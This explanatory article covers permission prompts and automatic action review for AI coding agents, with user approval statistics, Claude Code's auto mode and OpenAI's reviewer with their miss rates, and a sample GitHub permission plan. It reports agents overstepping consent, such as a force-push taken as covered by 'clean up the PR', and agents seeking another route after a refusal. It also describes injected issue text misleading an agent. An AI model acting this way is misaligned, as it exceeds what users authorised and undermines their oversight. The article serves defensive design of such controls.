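Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from 93% in the company's earlier reports. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do object when a prompt is worth reading.

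Anthropic also tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers at work may refuse more often, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Those differences don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

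Unclear approval prompts are part of the reason users let harmful actions through. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run any code.

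People may do better with fewer and plainer prompts. In Yan's study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in ordinary language. Participants who were asked to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. That is far above 13.6%, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. They still allowed about 40% of the unrequested actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

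Yan also tested rules that people set in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Part of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the exact gap between it and the other participants is uncertain. But a rule protects people only if it makes the decision in advance, as "never" did every time.

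Refusing a permission prompt may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another way after a refusal. A user who stops the agent from opening a password file may have meant to rule out anything that requires the password, but current prompts don't let the user say so. The study also suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action.

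### Automatic approval

Developers have responded by having a second model review the actions. Claude Code calls this auto mode, and since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Reading files and editing the project need no review. For most other actions, including shell commands, the system works as follows:

1. A fast check answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
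2. If it flags the action, a slower check reasons about whether the user authorised it.
3. If the slower check also objects, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way.
4. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to the user.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps out most injected text.

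In its first report, Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. The system blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the model took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history.

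The August figures come from different tests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

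OpenAI's Codex has a similar system, which reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) presents it as a middle option between frequent approval prompts and full access. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and the reviewer approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Claw Times reports that it caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic used different test cases, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

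Both companies measured their own products, and both benefit when agents run longer without stopping. Even so, there is fairly good evidence that an automatic reviewer does better than a tired person who has been approving requests all afternoon, though not that it does better than a person who reads each request carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems, and a miss rate of even 7% is too high for an action nobody can undo. It is sensible to let software handle routine decisions and have people review the few important ones that they can understand.

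### A permission plan for the GitHub job

Suppose octocat wants the agent to fix issue 1347 in Hello-World, a public repository, without supervising each step. A plan could look like this:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Identity | A GitHub App (GitHub's kind of account for software), installed on Hello-World only |
| Scopes | Issues: read. Contents: read and write. Pull requests: read and write |
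| Access token | Expires after an hour and stays in a proxy outside the sandbox |
| Files | The project folder and the programs the agent needs, but not the rest of octocat's files |
| Network | GitHub through the proxy, and downloads from one package registry |
| Automatic | Read the issue, edit code, run tests, push to `fix-1347`, open one pull request |
| Needs approval | Add a package, contact a new address, merge into `main` |
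| Blocked | Push to or delete any other branch, change repository settings, create repositories |

Scopes alone don't restrict an agent enough. On GitHub, write access to "contents", the permission that covers code, also lets an agent delete branches and merge pull requests, so the proxy allows only the listed operations and attaches the token to those. It also discards any other access token found in a stranger's issue, so the agent can't use that token to upload files to the stranger's account.

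GitHub should also enforce the most important limit itself, in case the proxy has a flaw. Octocat sets a rule that `main` accepts only pull requests that a reviewer has approved. The agent needs its own identity because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so octocat couldn't review the agent's work if the agent acted as octocat. Another setting cancels an approval when somebody adds new commits, so any changes the agent makes after octocat's review need a new approval.

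In the GitHub test described earlier, one agent needed 14 command-line calls to do the job. Approving each call would have required up to 14 prompts, most showing a raw command. Under this plan, octocat normally makes one decision while viewing the changed lines of code.

The agent can still write a bug, or a security hole if the issue's text misleads it, and octocat may miss it. If Hello-World runs its tests automatically on GitHub, they execute the agent's code as soon as the agent pushes the branch, before anyone has reviewed it, so octocat should keep passwords and publishing keys out of those tests. A malicious package could damage the project folder but not octocat's other files, and octocat can delete the folder and download a fresh copy.

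The plan would need changes if the repository were private. The agent could put private code anywhere public that the proxy lets it write, so octocat would have to keep the agent's branches and pull requests private too. The registry would also have to stay download-only, because otherwise an agent with a stranger's registry credential could publish the code as a package.
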